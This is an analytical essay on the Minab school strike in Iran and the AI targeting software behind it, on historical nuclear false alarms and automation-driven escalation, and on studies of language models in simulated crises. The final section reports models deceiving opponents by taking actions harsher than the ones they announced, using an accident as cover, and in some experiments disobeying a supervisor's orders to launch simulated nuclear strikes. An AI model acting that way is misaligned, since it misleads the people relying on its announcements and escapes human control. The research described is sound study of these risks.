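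No one was required to look at the entry again, either. Specialists designate buildings as targets years in advance, under several layers of oversight, a former defence official said in Reader Supported News' *Trump Relied on Unverified Intelligence to Blame Iran for Deadly School Strike*. After that, an entry may go without review until somebody considers a strike. The New York Times (2026) reported that the DIA had concentrated on Iran's missiles and on countries such as China and North Korea, and had historically given Iran's navy less attention. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and that by 2017 he could barely find people to do it.

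Old satellite pictures, which many accounts blame, may explain less than they seem to. The New York Times reported that the imagery was seven years old, which would date it to about 2019. By then the school had been separate from the base for about three years, and an analyst had already noticed changes. If these dates are right, the planners' own pictures probably showed the fence and the playground. Comparing those pictures with older ones, or asking why a naval facility needed a playground, would have helped more than newer pictures.

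Errors of this kind build up even if few buildings change use each year. The real rate is unknown, but if one military building in 200 passed into civilian use each year, about 34 entries in a list of 1,000 military buildings would be wrong after seven years without corrections, however accurate the missiles were.

### The checks before launch

An entry in MIDB does not authorize a strike. Under US doctrine, officers must first confirm that a proposed target is military, and they must look at all the available intelligence instead of relying on an existing label. According to Just Security, the process most likely failed at this stage. Officers at US Central Command reportedly turned the DIA's data into coordinates without checking the data against current images.

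A military lawyer must also confirm that each target is lawful, but a lawyer who saw only the DIA's label would have had no reason to object. An officer estimating civilian harm from the same label could have concluded that striking an apparently unoccupied military building posed little risk to civilians. Because these checks all relied on one record, a single error in it could cause them all to fail.

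Target vetting exists to catch this kind of error, but US doctrine makes it optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it before the first day of a new campaign. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it asked for formal vetting or whether anyone carried out a separate civilian-harm review of the site. By then the Pentagon had closed the offices it had set up to reduce such harm.

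Former officials interviewed by Albergotti (2026) for the Semafor article *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* said reviewers should also have looked at the target 24 to 48 hours before the strike. A reviewer who notices something odd can ask for computer-vision software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software is of limited help because it examines only sites that a person already finds suspicious. The former officials did not know whether anyone had requested a comparison for Minab.

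The most serious allegation is that commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence. In July, CNN reported that senior officers had received messages warning that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted", as Reed (2026) recounts in *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*. The warnings appeared in the Pentagon's own software for developing targets, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Two of CNN's sources said commanders bypassed them for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war.

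According to CNN's sources, the warnings were about the age of the intelligence and did not identify the building as a school. If hundreds of entries carried the same warning, commanders could not have used it to tell which sites were dangerous. That would be a reason to check the whole list, or at least to postpone strikes on sites near homes and schools if their entries were old.

Such a check might have been practical. If each target took an hour, which is only a guess, 25 analysts could recheck 1,000 targets in a 40-hour week, though the full list was longer. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* relays a report that planners had added hundreds of potential targets in the weeks before the attack, and that there was too much intelligence to handle. But buildings don't move, and the United States and Israel chose when to start the war, so the shortage of time was at least partly their own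 doing. The Patriot crew that had a minute to judge the Tornado did not choose that limit.

### What did the software do?

The label wrongly identifying the school as a naval building dates from when the building belonged to the base, no later than 2016. Project Maven began in 2017, so its software was not the source of the error. The dispute is about how Maven and the people using it handled it.

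Accounts differ on whether Maven proposed the site. Bloomberg reported that it did, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Semafor's sources said that people had probably chosen the target long before, from a list compiled over decades, and that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets. In March, Pentagon officials told a closed House briefing that AI had managed data but had not made the final choice of targets.

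Reports also disagree about the role of Claude, the language model in Maven. The Decoder reported that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, but The New York Times reported that it does not directly create targets. Some of this disagreement may be about wording. If Maven took an old database entry, ranked it and displayed it beside a suitable weapon, one official could call the result a recommendation and another could call it a list drawn up by people.

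In September, Bloomberg published an investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review. The officials cited over-reliance on AI as a contributing cause, alongside flawed intelligence, outdated imagery and staff cuts. Bloomberg also reported that some staff had expected Maven to flag stale data. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter article, summarizes Bloomberg's findings, but its headline goes well beyond them.

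Any staff who took the absence of an alert as a sign that the data was current made an error of omission. Palantir's software determines how the data looks to a reviewer, even if the data belonged to the government, as Palantir says. A map that shows a ten-year-old label in the same style as that morning's drone video makes the label seem current. Just Security warns that such a tool could give an old mistake a "false aura of analytical confidence".

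The Bloomberg and CNN accounts are hard to reconcile. Bloomberg described staff who expected the software to warn them, while CNN described commanders who bypassed its warnings. Both could be true if the alerts appeared where analysts developed targets but not where other people reviewed those targets in Maven. In that case, engineers could fix part of the problem by showing the alerts in both places. But if the people who approved the target saw the alerts, better software would probably not have prevented the strike.

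Semafor's sources go furthest in clearing AI, arguing that it would probably not have made this mistake because software that compared satellite images or searched the internet could have found the school. That is plausible, since much of the evidence was public. Some targeting experts now want automatic checks against services such as Google Maps. But both points apply only to software that somebody has set to look for contradictions. Maven was already in use before the strike, and either nobody used it for this purpose or it did not find the school.

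Crootof holds the Pentagon's process for choosing targets responsible and thinks it would be a mistake to blame the technology. She also thinks bad data probably led to the strike, and that AI lets bad data do harm faster and on a larger scale. Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) similarly argues that asking whether AI misidentified the school is too narrow, because AI may amplify failures that it did not create.

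David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. He is probably right, but as with the Tornado, this does not show how much the software contributed.

### What the Pentagon has not released

After a noteworthy strike, the US military usually assesses the damage in three stages. It completed the first two within a week of the Minab strike, and they indicated that the United States was responsible. In the third stage, analysts, typically from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to work out what happened. Nobody had ordered that review by early July, as Cohen reported for CNN in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*.

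A US official told CNN that an independent investigation was meant to replace the third stage, because agencies with a role in the strike should not examine it. That concern is reasonable, because the DIA had supplied the wrong label. But one of Cohen's sources said that both reviews could have run at the same time, and suggested that leaders wanted to avoid another embarrassment. In 2025, a third-stage DIA assessment had contradicted Trump's claim that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

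A general from outside Central Command led the investigation and submitted a first version in April, according to members of Congress. Central Command then kept the report and let only a handful of officers see the details. The official attributed the delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. Meanwhile, commanders who were still ordering strikes on Iran could not learn from the interviews with those involved, so the review lost most of its value as a precaution.

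On 13 July, lawmakers demanded that the Pentagon release the findings of the investigation into the school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Hegseth had told staff the report would not be released until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The report had been nearly finished for months, according to *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (Crust News, 2026). By early December, the Pentagon had apparently not published it.

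American officials have come close to admitting responsibility but have not formally accepted it. On 19 May, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile, according to *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026). Trump said in July that old intelligence might have been to blame, but doubted that a conclusive report was possible. He also suggested, without evidence, that images of American missile fragments at the site might be AI-generated.

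A UN fact-finding mission wrote to the US government three times and received no reply. In September it reported "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of "launching an indiscriminate attack". The mission's count of at least 178 civilian deaths also includes those from a strike on a sports complex and homes in Lamerd, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

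The mission also rejected the possibility that missiles meant for the base had hit the school by accident, and concluded that the United States had intentionally targeted the building (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). People can intentionally target a building without knowing that it is a school. If the people who approved the target believed it was part of the base, the deaths were an unintended outcome in the sense used here, even if those people were grossly careless.

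Just Security considers the failure to verify the target a violation of the law of war in its own right. But under the statute of the International Criminal Court, which the United States has not joined, attacking civilian buildings is a crime only if the attacker acts with intent and knowledge. A commander could also be liable for consciously disregarding clear information about a violation. CNN's account of bypassed warnings would strengthen such a case, but a warning that a file is old is weaker evidence than a warning that a building is a school. Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under US military law that requires only negligence, a more realistic charge.

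### Would the strike have happened without AI?

If planners had used the same records without Maven, the label would still have been wrong, the analyst's note in a separate tool, and vetting optional. The lawyers would still have seen a naval building. A larger staff might have included somebody who knew about the school or asked how old the record was. But planners working without Maven mistakenly bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, reportedly because they relied on an outdated map.

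If somebody had corrected the record in 2019, the school would probably have survived, even with Maven working just as fast. Military experts told Semafor that planners would have removed the site from the list if they had identified it as a school. The strike therefore depended on the wrong record, which AI did not produce.

It is harder to say whether commanders would have bypassed the warnings without AI, because armies rushed at the start of wars long before Maven. But these commanders were filling a first-day target list that CSIS estimates was ten times as long as would have been possible before Maven. At one hour per target, 25 analysts could have rechecked a list of 100 in four hours, so commanders would have had much less reason to skip the check. The reported expectation that Maven would flag stale data could not have arisen without the software.

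The pace may also have affected how many people died. Staff were closing the school because the war had begun, so a strike even a day later would probably have hit an almost empty building. A shorter list of first-day targets might have left out a naval base in Minab. But Trump had made Iran's navy a main target of the war, so planners might have ranked the base high enough to include it even on a short list. The Pentagon has not disclosed how high it ranked.

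## Have false alarms and automatic responses brought states close to war?

Officers who watch for a nuclear attack have only minutes to check a warning, whereas the planners of the Minab strike could have taken days to check an old record. An intercontinental missile arrives about 30 minutes after launch, and one from a nearby submarine can arrive much sooner. In 1979, 1980 and 1983, American or Soviet warning systems gave false warnings of attack. Nobody launched a missile in response, but experts still disagree about how close these alarms came to starting a war.

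### The American warning system

In *Recent False Alerts From the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) described how the system worked. Satellites detected the heat of rocket engines, and ground radars later detected the missiles themselves. A natural event that fooled one kind of sensor was unlikely to fool the other. The North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD), a joint US-Canadian headquarters in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to three other command posts. One belonged to Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled the nuclear bombers, and the other two served the Pentagon.

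When something looked suspicious, the duty officers held a conference call. A second level of call brought in senior commanders, and a third would have included the president. Between January 1979 and June 1980, officers held 3,703 routine calls and another 147, about one every four days, to assess possible threats to North America. Four incidents reached the second level and none reached the third. All the threats were false alarms, so the officers got no practice in handling a real attack.

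### A simulated attack, November 1979

On the morning of 9 November 1979, American screens showed a massive Soviet attack. The National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, puts it at 1,400 missiles. The Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) reports that NORAD was testing its computers with software that simulated an attack, and the simulated data somehow reached the live displays. Engineers could not reproduce the fault. Many accounts instead blame a technician who loaded the wrong training tape.

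At least ten fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command aircraft, without the president. Crews in the control bunkers for land-based nuclear missiles received a preliminary warning. Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reports that officers then checked the satellite data and called the radar stations, and neither showed an attack. An air force history page, *November 9, 1979*, reports that the test data ran for three minutes and that NORAD took eight minutes to conclude that there was no attack. The display gave the officers little reason for doubt because programmers had designed the simulation to look like the attack they feared.

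### A failed chip, June 1980

NORAD checked its communication lines by constantly sending the other command posts a message in the format of an attack report, with zeros for the number of missiles. On 3 June 1980, at about 2:26 a.m. in Washington, a faulty 46-cent chip began turning some of the zeros into twos. The screen at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles and, 18 seconds later, many more. The duty officer ordered bomber crews to board their aircraft and start the engines. The screen cleared, then showed land-based missiles, while the Pentagon's screen showed a different attack.

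The command posts concluded within minutes that the data were false. According to Hart and Goldwater, they did so because the sensors had detected nothing, the numbers followed no logical pattern, and the posts were receiving different figures. NORAD's own staff could not see what their computer was sending to the other posts.

Even so, the incident lasted about half an hour. The Pentagon's duty officer called a second-level conference, supposedly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But calling the conference set off standard preparations for war, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed there was no attack.

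The fault appeared three times, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June. *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from Defense Secretary Harold Brown to President Carter, describes the first incident, which lasted six seconds, and the 6 June repeat. Engineers had added software after 3 June to catch the error, but the software did not detect it immediately when it recurred. Strategic Air Command crews started their engines again, even though NORAD was running the same equipment to try to reproduce the fault.

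The line check was a safeguard that created a danger, much like the bomber near Thule in Sagan's example. NORAD changed the message so that it no longer resembled an attack report. It also built a separate site for testing software, which GAO expected to prevent a repeat of the November error (*NORAD's Missile Warning System*, 1981).

In his memoirs, the former White House official Robert Gates recounts a false alarm that Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, described to him. Brzezinski was woken at three in the morning by a call reporting that 250 Soviet missiles had been launched, and a second call raised the number to 2,200. A minute before he intended to call the president, a third call reported that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account dates the alarm to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980.

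June fits the call to Brzezinski better than November, because the November alarm came during the day and a number such as 2,200 is consistent with a chip fault that turned zeros into twos. But Gates blamed exercise tapes, which fits November, so he or Brzezinski may have merged the two events. If the call came in June, Brzezinski was preparing to wake the president after the command posts had dismissed the data.

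### Sunlight on clouds, September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of a bunker near Moscow that received data from new Soviet warning satellites. The system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. Three weeks earlier, the Soviet Union had shot down a South Korean airliner, and relations with Washington were very tense.

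In *False alarm, nuclear danger*, Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) think the satellite detected sunlight reflected off high clouds above a missile base in Montana. Soviet designers had chosen a shallow viewing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most reflected light. Near the autumn equinox, however, the sun, clouds and satellite lined up so that the clouds acted as mirrors. The Soviet Union later added a satellite that viewed the missile fields from another angle.

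According to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*, Petrov judged the alarm false because he thought a real American attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new satellites, and the ground radars showed nothing. The radar evidence can't have helped him at first. The satellites were meant to give about 30 minutes' warning and the radars about 15, so real missiles would not have appeared on radar for roughly 15 minutes.

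### Did human judgment save the day?

Petrov judged the 1983 alarm false because he expected a real attack to be massive. The same reasoning would have failed in November 1979, when American screens showed a massive attack. Forden thinks the Soviet Union might have fired its missiles if the sunlight that caused the 1983 alarm had produced hundreds of apparent launches. People ended the American alarms mainly by checking sensors that the faults had not affected.

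Invented figures can illustrate how much such a check helps. Suppose a country has one convincing false alarm a year and a 1% yearly chance of a real surprise attack, so about 1 alarm in 100 is real. If the radars would miss only 1 real attack in 100 and they detect nothing, the chance that the alarm is real falls to about 1 in 10,000. But in a crisis, leaders may think an alarm is as likely to be real as false. The same radar result would then lower the chance only to about 1 in 100, which might seem too high to ignore.

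It is also unclear how much depended on Petrov, who acted well but was probably not the last safeguard against war. Forden wrote in one account that Petrov refused to pass the alert to his superiors. But Forden and colleagues suggest that the computer may have sent it to the General Staff automatically, since Petrov recalled officers there calling him for more information. If Petrov had confirmed the attack, officers at several higher levels would still have had to assess it. Later research on Soviet planning suggests that leaders intended to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil before retaliating, and that a warning alone could have led to a preparatory order at most.

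In June 1980, SAC's duty officer followed his instructions, which were to alert the bombers at any sign of attack. This did little harm because the crews could switch their engines off again. SAC later told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's reports with data straight from the sensors before acting.

Senators Hart and Goldwater concluded that the United States had "in no way" been close to unleashing nuclear war. They pointed out that senior leaders would have had to take many more steps before any bomber left on an attack. GAO reported in 1981 that the false alarms "nearly caused an international crisis", and testified in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". These accounts may be compatible, because a crisis or a premature reaction can fall well short of nuclear war.

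A false alarm is close to causing a war if the remaining safeguards are also likely to fail, and nobody can measure that chance directly. In both American cases, the main safeguard was that sensors detected no missiles, so a real launch during the alarm could have removed it. In March 1980, Soviet forces fired four submarine missiles in a training exercise, and the path of one initially seemed to threaten the United States. The chance of such a launch during the eight minutes of the November alarm was tiny. In a crisis, though, both sides move and test their forces more, which makes such coincidences more likely, and leaders are also more ready to believe that an attack is under way.

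### How automation could widen a conflict

States can escalate inadvertently even when nobody believes a false alarm. One side may disperse its bombers to protect them, and the other may think it is preparing to attack and put its own missiles on alert. Each side acts deliberately, but neither expects the other's reaction. Five days after the November 1979 alarm, the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev wrote to Carter that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". The following year, reporters asked Pentagon officials whether Soviet officers who saw an American alert might start a chain reaction. One official would say only that he hoped the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

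Automation could leave people even less time to verify what they see. In October 1979, a radar misidentified a falling rocket body as a submarine-launched missile near Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes a White House military aide who wondered how to use "the remaining four or five minutes". A month later, NORAD needed eight minutes to dismiss another false alarm. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, Scharre argues that each state may automate more of its forces simply to keep up with its rivals, until all of them have less control than they wanted.

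Automation may also hide intent. If an uncrewed boat fires on a patrol ship, the ship's government can't tell whether a commander ordered the shot, the software failed or a third party hacked the boat. The boat's owner can blame a malfunction, but would probably do the same after a deliberate attack. The owner may not know the cause either, as the unexplained downing of three American jets over Kuwait shows.

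Two automated forces could also react to each other. Suppose each side answers every attack with one 20% larger. After 20 responses, the attacks are about 38 times as large as the first. If each response is instead 20% smaller, they shrink to about 1% of the original size. Whether the fighting grows therefore depends on the rule for responding, and faster responses leave people less time to change that rule. At one response an hour, 20 responses take 20 hours, but at one every five seconds they take 100 seconds. CNAS (2021), the think tank that published Danzig's report, warns that fighting at such speeds would also be harder to end.

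### What the flash crash can and cannot show

Writers on this danger often compare it to the stock market crash of 6 May 2010, and CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* notes the resulting fear of "flash wars". US market regulators found that an investment fund's program had begun selling 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, at a pace tied to trading volume but not to price. High-speed trading programs bought some of them and quickly resold them to one another. This raised the volume, which made the fund's program sell faster. In one 14-second period, the high-speed traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.

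The futures exchange then automatically halted trading for five seconds. Prices stopped falling, and the market recovered most of its losses within about half an hour. Each program had followed its own rules, so none had malfunctioned in the ordinary sense.

The exchange could impose the pause on everyone at once. Two states at war have no outside authority to do this, so they would have to agree on any halt themselves, and each might suspect the other of using it to prepare an attack. In other ways, the analogy exaggerates the danger. Trading programs can buy and sell contracts thousands of times a minute, but ships take hours to move and missile launchers run out of missiles. Cyberattacks have fewer physical limits, so the comparison fits them better than it fits naval combat.

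### One wargame

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), a report by the American research institute RAND, describes a wargame about a conventional conflict between forces with AI and autonomous systems. The human players could choose how much autonomy to give their systems, and they changed the settings to signal resolve. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

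Using autonomy as a signal gives commanders a reason to loosen control during a crisis, when mistakes are most dangerous. The opponent also has to notice and understand the change. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at interpreting such signals, especially signals that the other side wants to de-escalate. The game also suggested that crewed forces may deter an enemy better than uncrewed ones.

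A single game can show that such escalation is possible, but not how often it would happen. Its result also depends on the designers' assumptions about how the machines behave. To measure the effect of autonomy, researchers would need to run many games with and without it, using the same scenario and similar players.

A larger series of games in a related field, with 580 players in 115 teams, examined cyberattacks against nuclear command systems. Some players tried to protect their ability to retaliate by relying on automated launch or giving launch authority to lower-ranking officers. The researchers concluded that the players' confidence in these remedies increased the danger of accidental or inadvertent nuclear use.

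### Better sensors and lost drones

Satellites and radars can also calm a crisis, and they helped to end both American false alarms. Forden argues that satellites played a similar role in January 1995, when Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket might be an American missile meant to blind their radars. President Boris Yeltsin activated the briefcase he would use to consult his commanders about a nuclear response. Forden reasons that Russia's satellites were watching the American missile fields and must have shown Yeltsin that there was no mass launch, but this is an inference about what he saw.

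Uncrewed aircraft may also help states avoid war, because a government that loses one has no deaths to avenge. On 20 June 2019, Iran shot down a large US surveillance drone near the Strait of Hormuz. President Trump approved strikes on Iran but called them off, saying they might have killed 150 people and would have been disproportionate to the loss of a drone. An Iranian commander said his forces had chosen not to shoot at a crewed American aircraft nearby. In March 2023, a Russian fighter collided with a US drone over the Black Sea and brought it down, and the United States again refrained from a military response.

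The United States did respond with military force after a drone attack on a US base in Jordan killed three American soldiers in January 2024. It used Maven to help plan the strikes, which hit more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. This suggests that deaths may make military retaliation more likely, but the cases differ in many other ways. Trump had other reasons to avoid a war in 2019, and American officials said that the United States had carried out a cyberattack on Iran instead.

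Drones can also encourage risk-taking because losing one matters less than losing a pilot. A state may send drones where it would not send pilots, and its opponent may shoot at them more readily. If each encounter were half as likely to escalate but there were three times as many, the overall risk would rise by about half. RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026) describes the effect of uncrewed systems on leaders' readiness to use lethal force as unclear.

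### AI in nuclear warning

AI could affect nuclear decisions without controlling a launch. Fujimoto and Benz point out that the Pentagon plans to integrate nuclear command and communications into Joint All-Domain Command and Control, its project to link sensors and commanders across the armed forces. AI is meant to organize and analyse the incoming data. If its summary replaced the separate sensor displays, officers could no longer compare them, as they did to discover the errors of 1979 and 1980. Promises that humans will make the final decision on nuclear use do not prevent this.

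Such software would be difficult to train because there are no recordings of a real nuclear attack. Developers would have to use simulations, and software trained on them might have classified the November 1979 data as a real attack. But a program that compared all the sources could have detected the contradictions of June 1980 within seconds. The result would depend on whether the designers kept the sensor data separate and showed officers where the sources disagreed.

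*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* expects automation bias to decline as people gain experience with AI. But operators can gain little experience of nuclear attacks, and years without incident could make them trust the system more. The article considers second-strike forces, weapons that can survive an attack and be used to retaliate, fundamental to AI's effect on stability. A government that fears losing these weapons may feel it has to act on a warning, when it could otherwise wait for more evidence.

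The nuclear specialist Bruce Blair objected to American plans to launch missiles while an attack was still under way. These plans weakened the older safeguard of waiting for confirmation. In the 1980s, the Soviet Union developed a partly automatic alternative known as Perimeter. If nuclear weapons had exploded and contact with the leadership was lost, a few officers in a bunker could send launch orders to the surviving missiles. In principle, this let leaders wait out a doubtful warning, because retaliation no longer depended on their survival. But it also left the final check to a few officers who would have had no one to consult.

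## Do language models escalate simulated crises?

Military staffs now use language models, including those in Maven, to summarise intelligence and draft options. If a model favours force more than a competent officer would, its advice to commanders could help widen a conflict. According to *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026), the Iran war and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon showed how widely the US military already uses such models.

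Researchers have looked for a bias toward escalation by having language models play governments in simulated crises. The models often escalate, sometimes to nuclear weapons. But the results depend so heavily on the simulation's rules and wording that no published escalation rate is a good guide to how models would behave in a real crisis.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) tested language models by having each one run eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days. Each day, the model chose up to three actions for each country from a list of 27, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A second model described the consequences. Some games began in peace, others after an invasion or a cyberattack.

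The researchers scored each action by its severity. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025), which later reused the design, reports that scores ran from −2 for steps such as peace talks to 60 for nuclear escalation. A country therefore needed 30 peaceful actions to offset one nuclear strike, and a few violent choices could dominate its score.

All five models showed some form of escalation, and most escalated even from a peaceful start. The escalation was often sudden and hard to predict. The simulated countries tended to build up arms against each other, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Fujimoto and Benz point out that peaceful actions were still more common than escalatory ones.

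GPT-4-Base was the most escalatory and unpredictable model. It was also the only one not trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and its developer trains it to produce the kind they prefer. In a policy brief, *Escalation Risks from LLMs in Military and Diplomatic Contexts* (2024), the same researchers took this as a sign that such training matters. It probably does, but one model without that training is weak evidence.

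The other four were GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Llama 2. Developers have long since replaced all of them, so the study is mainly of historical interest. Fujimoto and Benz also cite 2025 experiments by Xu and colleagues on 12 later models, some of which disobeyed a supervisor's orders and launched simulated nuclear strikes. Those models, including Claude 3.5 and o1, are also out of date.

### Payne's nuclear crises

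In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had three newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash, lead rival nuclear powers in simulated crises. The study led to headlines about "bloodthirsty" AI, according to *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026). Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. The two countries loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The country with 1,944 warheads had a much smaller army than the other, which had 347 warheads.

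On each turn, a model assessed the situation and predicted its opponent's move. It then announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions formed a ladder with eight kinds of concession, a return to the pre-crisis positions, 11 kinds of diplomatic, economic or conventional military pressure, and 10 nuclear steps. The models received descriptions of the actions but not their numerical values.

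The side that took the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap between the two actions, and a lead of five points won the game. Nine games could last up to 40 turns, and the other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns. Payne also included accidents by giving any nuclear step a 5% to 15% chance of moving one to three steps up the ladder, and the opponent could not tell that this was unintended.

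In 95% of the games, at least one side reached "limited nuclear use" or a higher step. In 76%, at least one side reached the level of threatening to destroy cities. Claude reached limited use or higher in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%. The opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear moves.

Full strategic nuclear war happened three times in the simulations. Gemini chose it deliberately once, and the accident rule escalated GPT-5.2's actions to it twice, once from a final warning one step below and once from a campaign of tactical strikes three steps below. A forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, mainly criticizes this rule.

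The 95% figure may include games in which nobody used a nuclear weapon, because two of the steps above limited use are threats. It is also a share of games rather than of decisions. One of Payne's tables lists only 28 choices at or above limited use, out of roughly 650, although it leaves out those made on a game's last turn.

### Deception and deadlines

Claude's actions matched its announcements 84% of the time at low levels of escalation. At middle levels, its actions exceeded its announcements 70% of the time. In one game, its private reasoning described an earlier accident as possible "cover for this deliberate nuclear posturing". Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time overall, and its reasoning often described unpredictability as useful.

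Payne's most dramatic example of deception is weaker than it looks. GPT-5.2 showed restraint for most of one game, then struck on turn 19, which Payne describes as exploiting a reputation. But on that turn the model both announced and chose a campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which the accident rule then turned into full nuclear war.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently in games with deadlines. It lost all four open-ended games against the other models but won six of eight with deadlines. It reached limited nuclear use or higher in all eight games with deadlines, but in only one of its six open-ended appearances (the game against itself counts as two). If deadlines made no difference, a split that uneven would occur by chance only about three times in 1,000. On the last turn of a contest for mineral rights, the model wrote that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is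 certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical nuclear weapon and won.

However, the deadline games also had different scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a nuclear attack, and in another it was trying to overthrow the government. Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

### What the rules rewarded

Payne found it striking that no model ever chose any of the eight concessions. A simple explanation is that the rules gave territory to whoever escalated further, so conceding usually meant losing ground. Mutual destruction ended the game only if both sides chose full nuclear war on the same turn. The briefing for the first-strike scenario also stated that success "requires decisive nuclear action". These rules and instructions gave a player trying to win good reasons to use nuclear weapons.

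The study is therefore good evidence that these models would use simulated nuclear weapons when doing so served their goal, and that their safety training did not prevent it. It is much weaker evidence that they would choose nuclear weapons over another way to succeed.

An experiment published by War on the Rocks, a website on defence and strategy, supports this distinction. In the first two rounds, the models chose their own aims and found ways to end the crisis, even after the researchers gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons. In the third round, the researchers told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, and nuclear strikes followed.

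In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) removed the scoring. The team, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and asked eight models to recommend one of a few fixed responses. Each model answered every version of every scenario five times, for about 380,000 answers. Every model recommended nuclear use in fewer than 2% of its answers on escalation, but the models recommended nuclear threats in 8% to 22% of answers, depending on the model.

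Those answers also often changed when the researchers repeated the same escalation question. All five answers agreed only 43% of the time, and on 24% of the questions the same model recommended both nuclear and non-nuclear options. An officer who asked only once would not see this variation. A more consistent model was not necessarily more restrained, since Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent on escalation and also recommended nuclear use most often.

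The country the models were advising affected their recommendations more than added sentences about a threat to national survival and a possible nuclear strike. On average, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues do not call this difference bias, because it may partly reflect real differences in nuclear policy.

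At the other extreme, Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, made a nuclear launch the best move by design. A model advised a nuclear-armed country in the last round of a game against a country with no nuclear weapons. Launching won at once, with no possible retaliation, and the prompt did not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, with very different results:

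| Study | Task | How often GPT-5.2 chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one response to a crisis | Under 2% of answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Win territory within 40 turns | 1 of 6 appearances (use or a higher step) |
| Payne, deadline | Win territory within 12 to 20 turns | 8 of 8 appearances (use or a higher step) |
| Touchent | Win the last round against a defenceless country | 93–100% of runs |

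The rows measure different things, since a game with many turns offers more chances to use a weapon. Even so, one model's rate ranged from under 2% to 100%, which suggests that the task matters at least as much as the model.

### How much can wording change?

Elbaum and Panter of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, consider calls to restrict language models in national security premature. They reran Rivera's game from its peaceful start with a small model, Mistral-7B, and tried two remedies that any user could apply. They lowered the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is, and added fewer than 50 words to a prompt of about 1,800.

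The average escalation score was 6.37 at a temperature of 1, 38% lower at 0.5 and 48% lower at 0.01. Asking the model to write about how to balance its goals against the risk of unwanted reactions reduced the score by 28%, and asking it to write about de-escalation reduced it by 57%. A short summary of research on escalation reduced it by only 8%.

They argue that earlier studies tested models that nobody had carefully configured. Their own model had less safety training than most commercial ones, so they expected it to be harder to restrain, and they think better models could achieve more. They would rather teach officials to use such software well, since officials will use it anyway.

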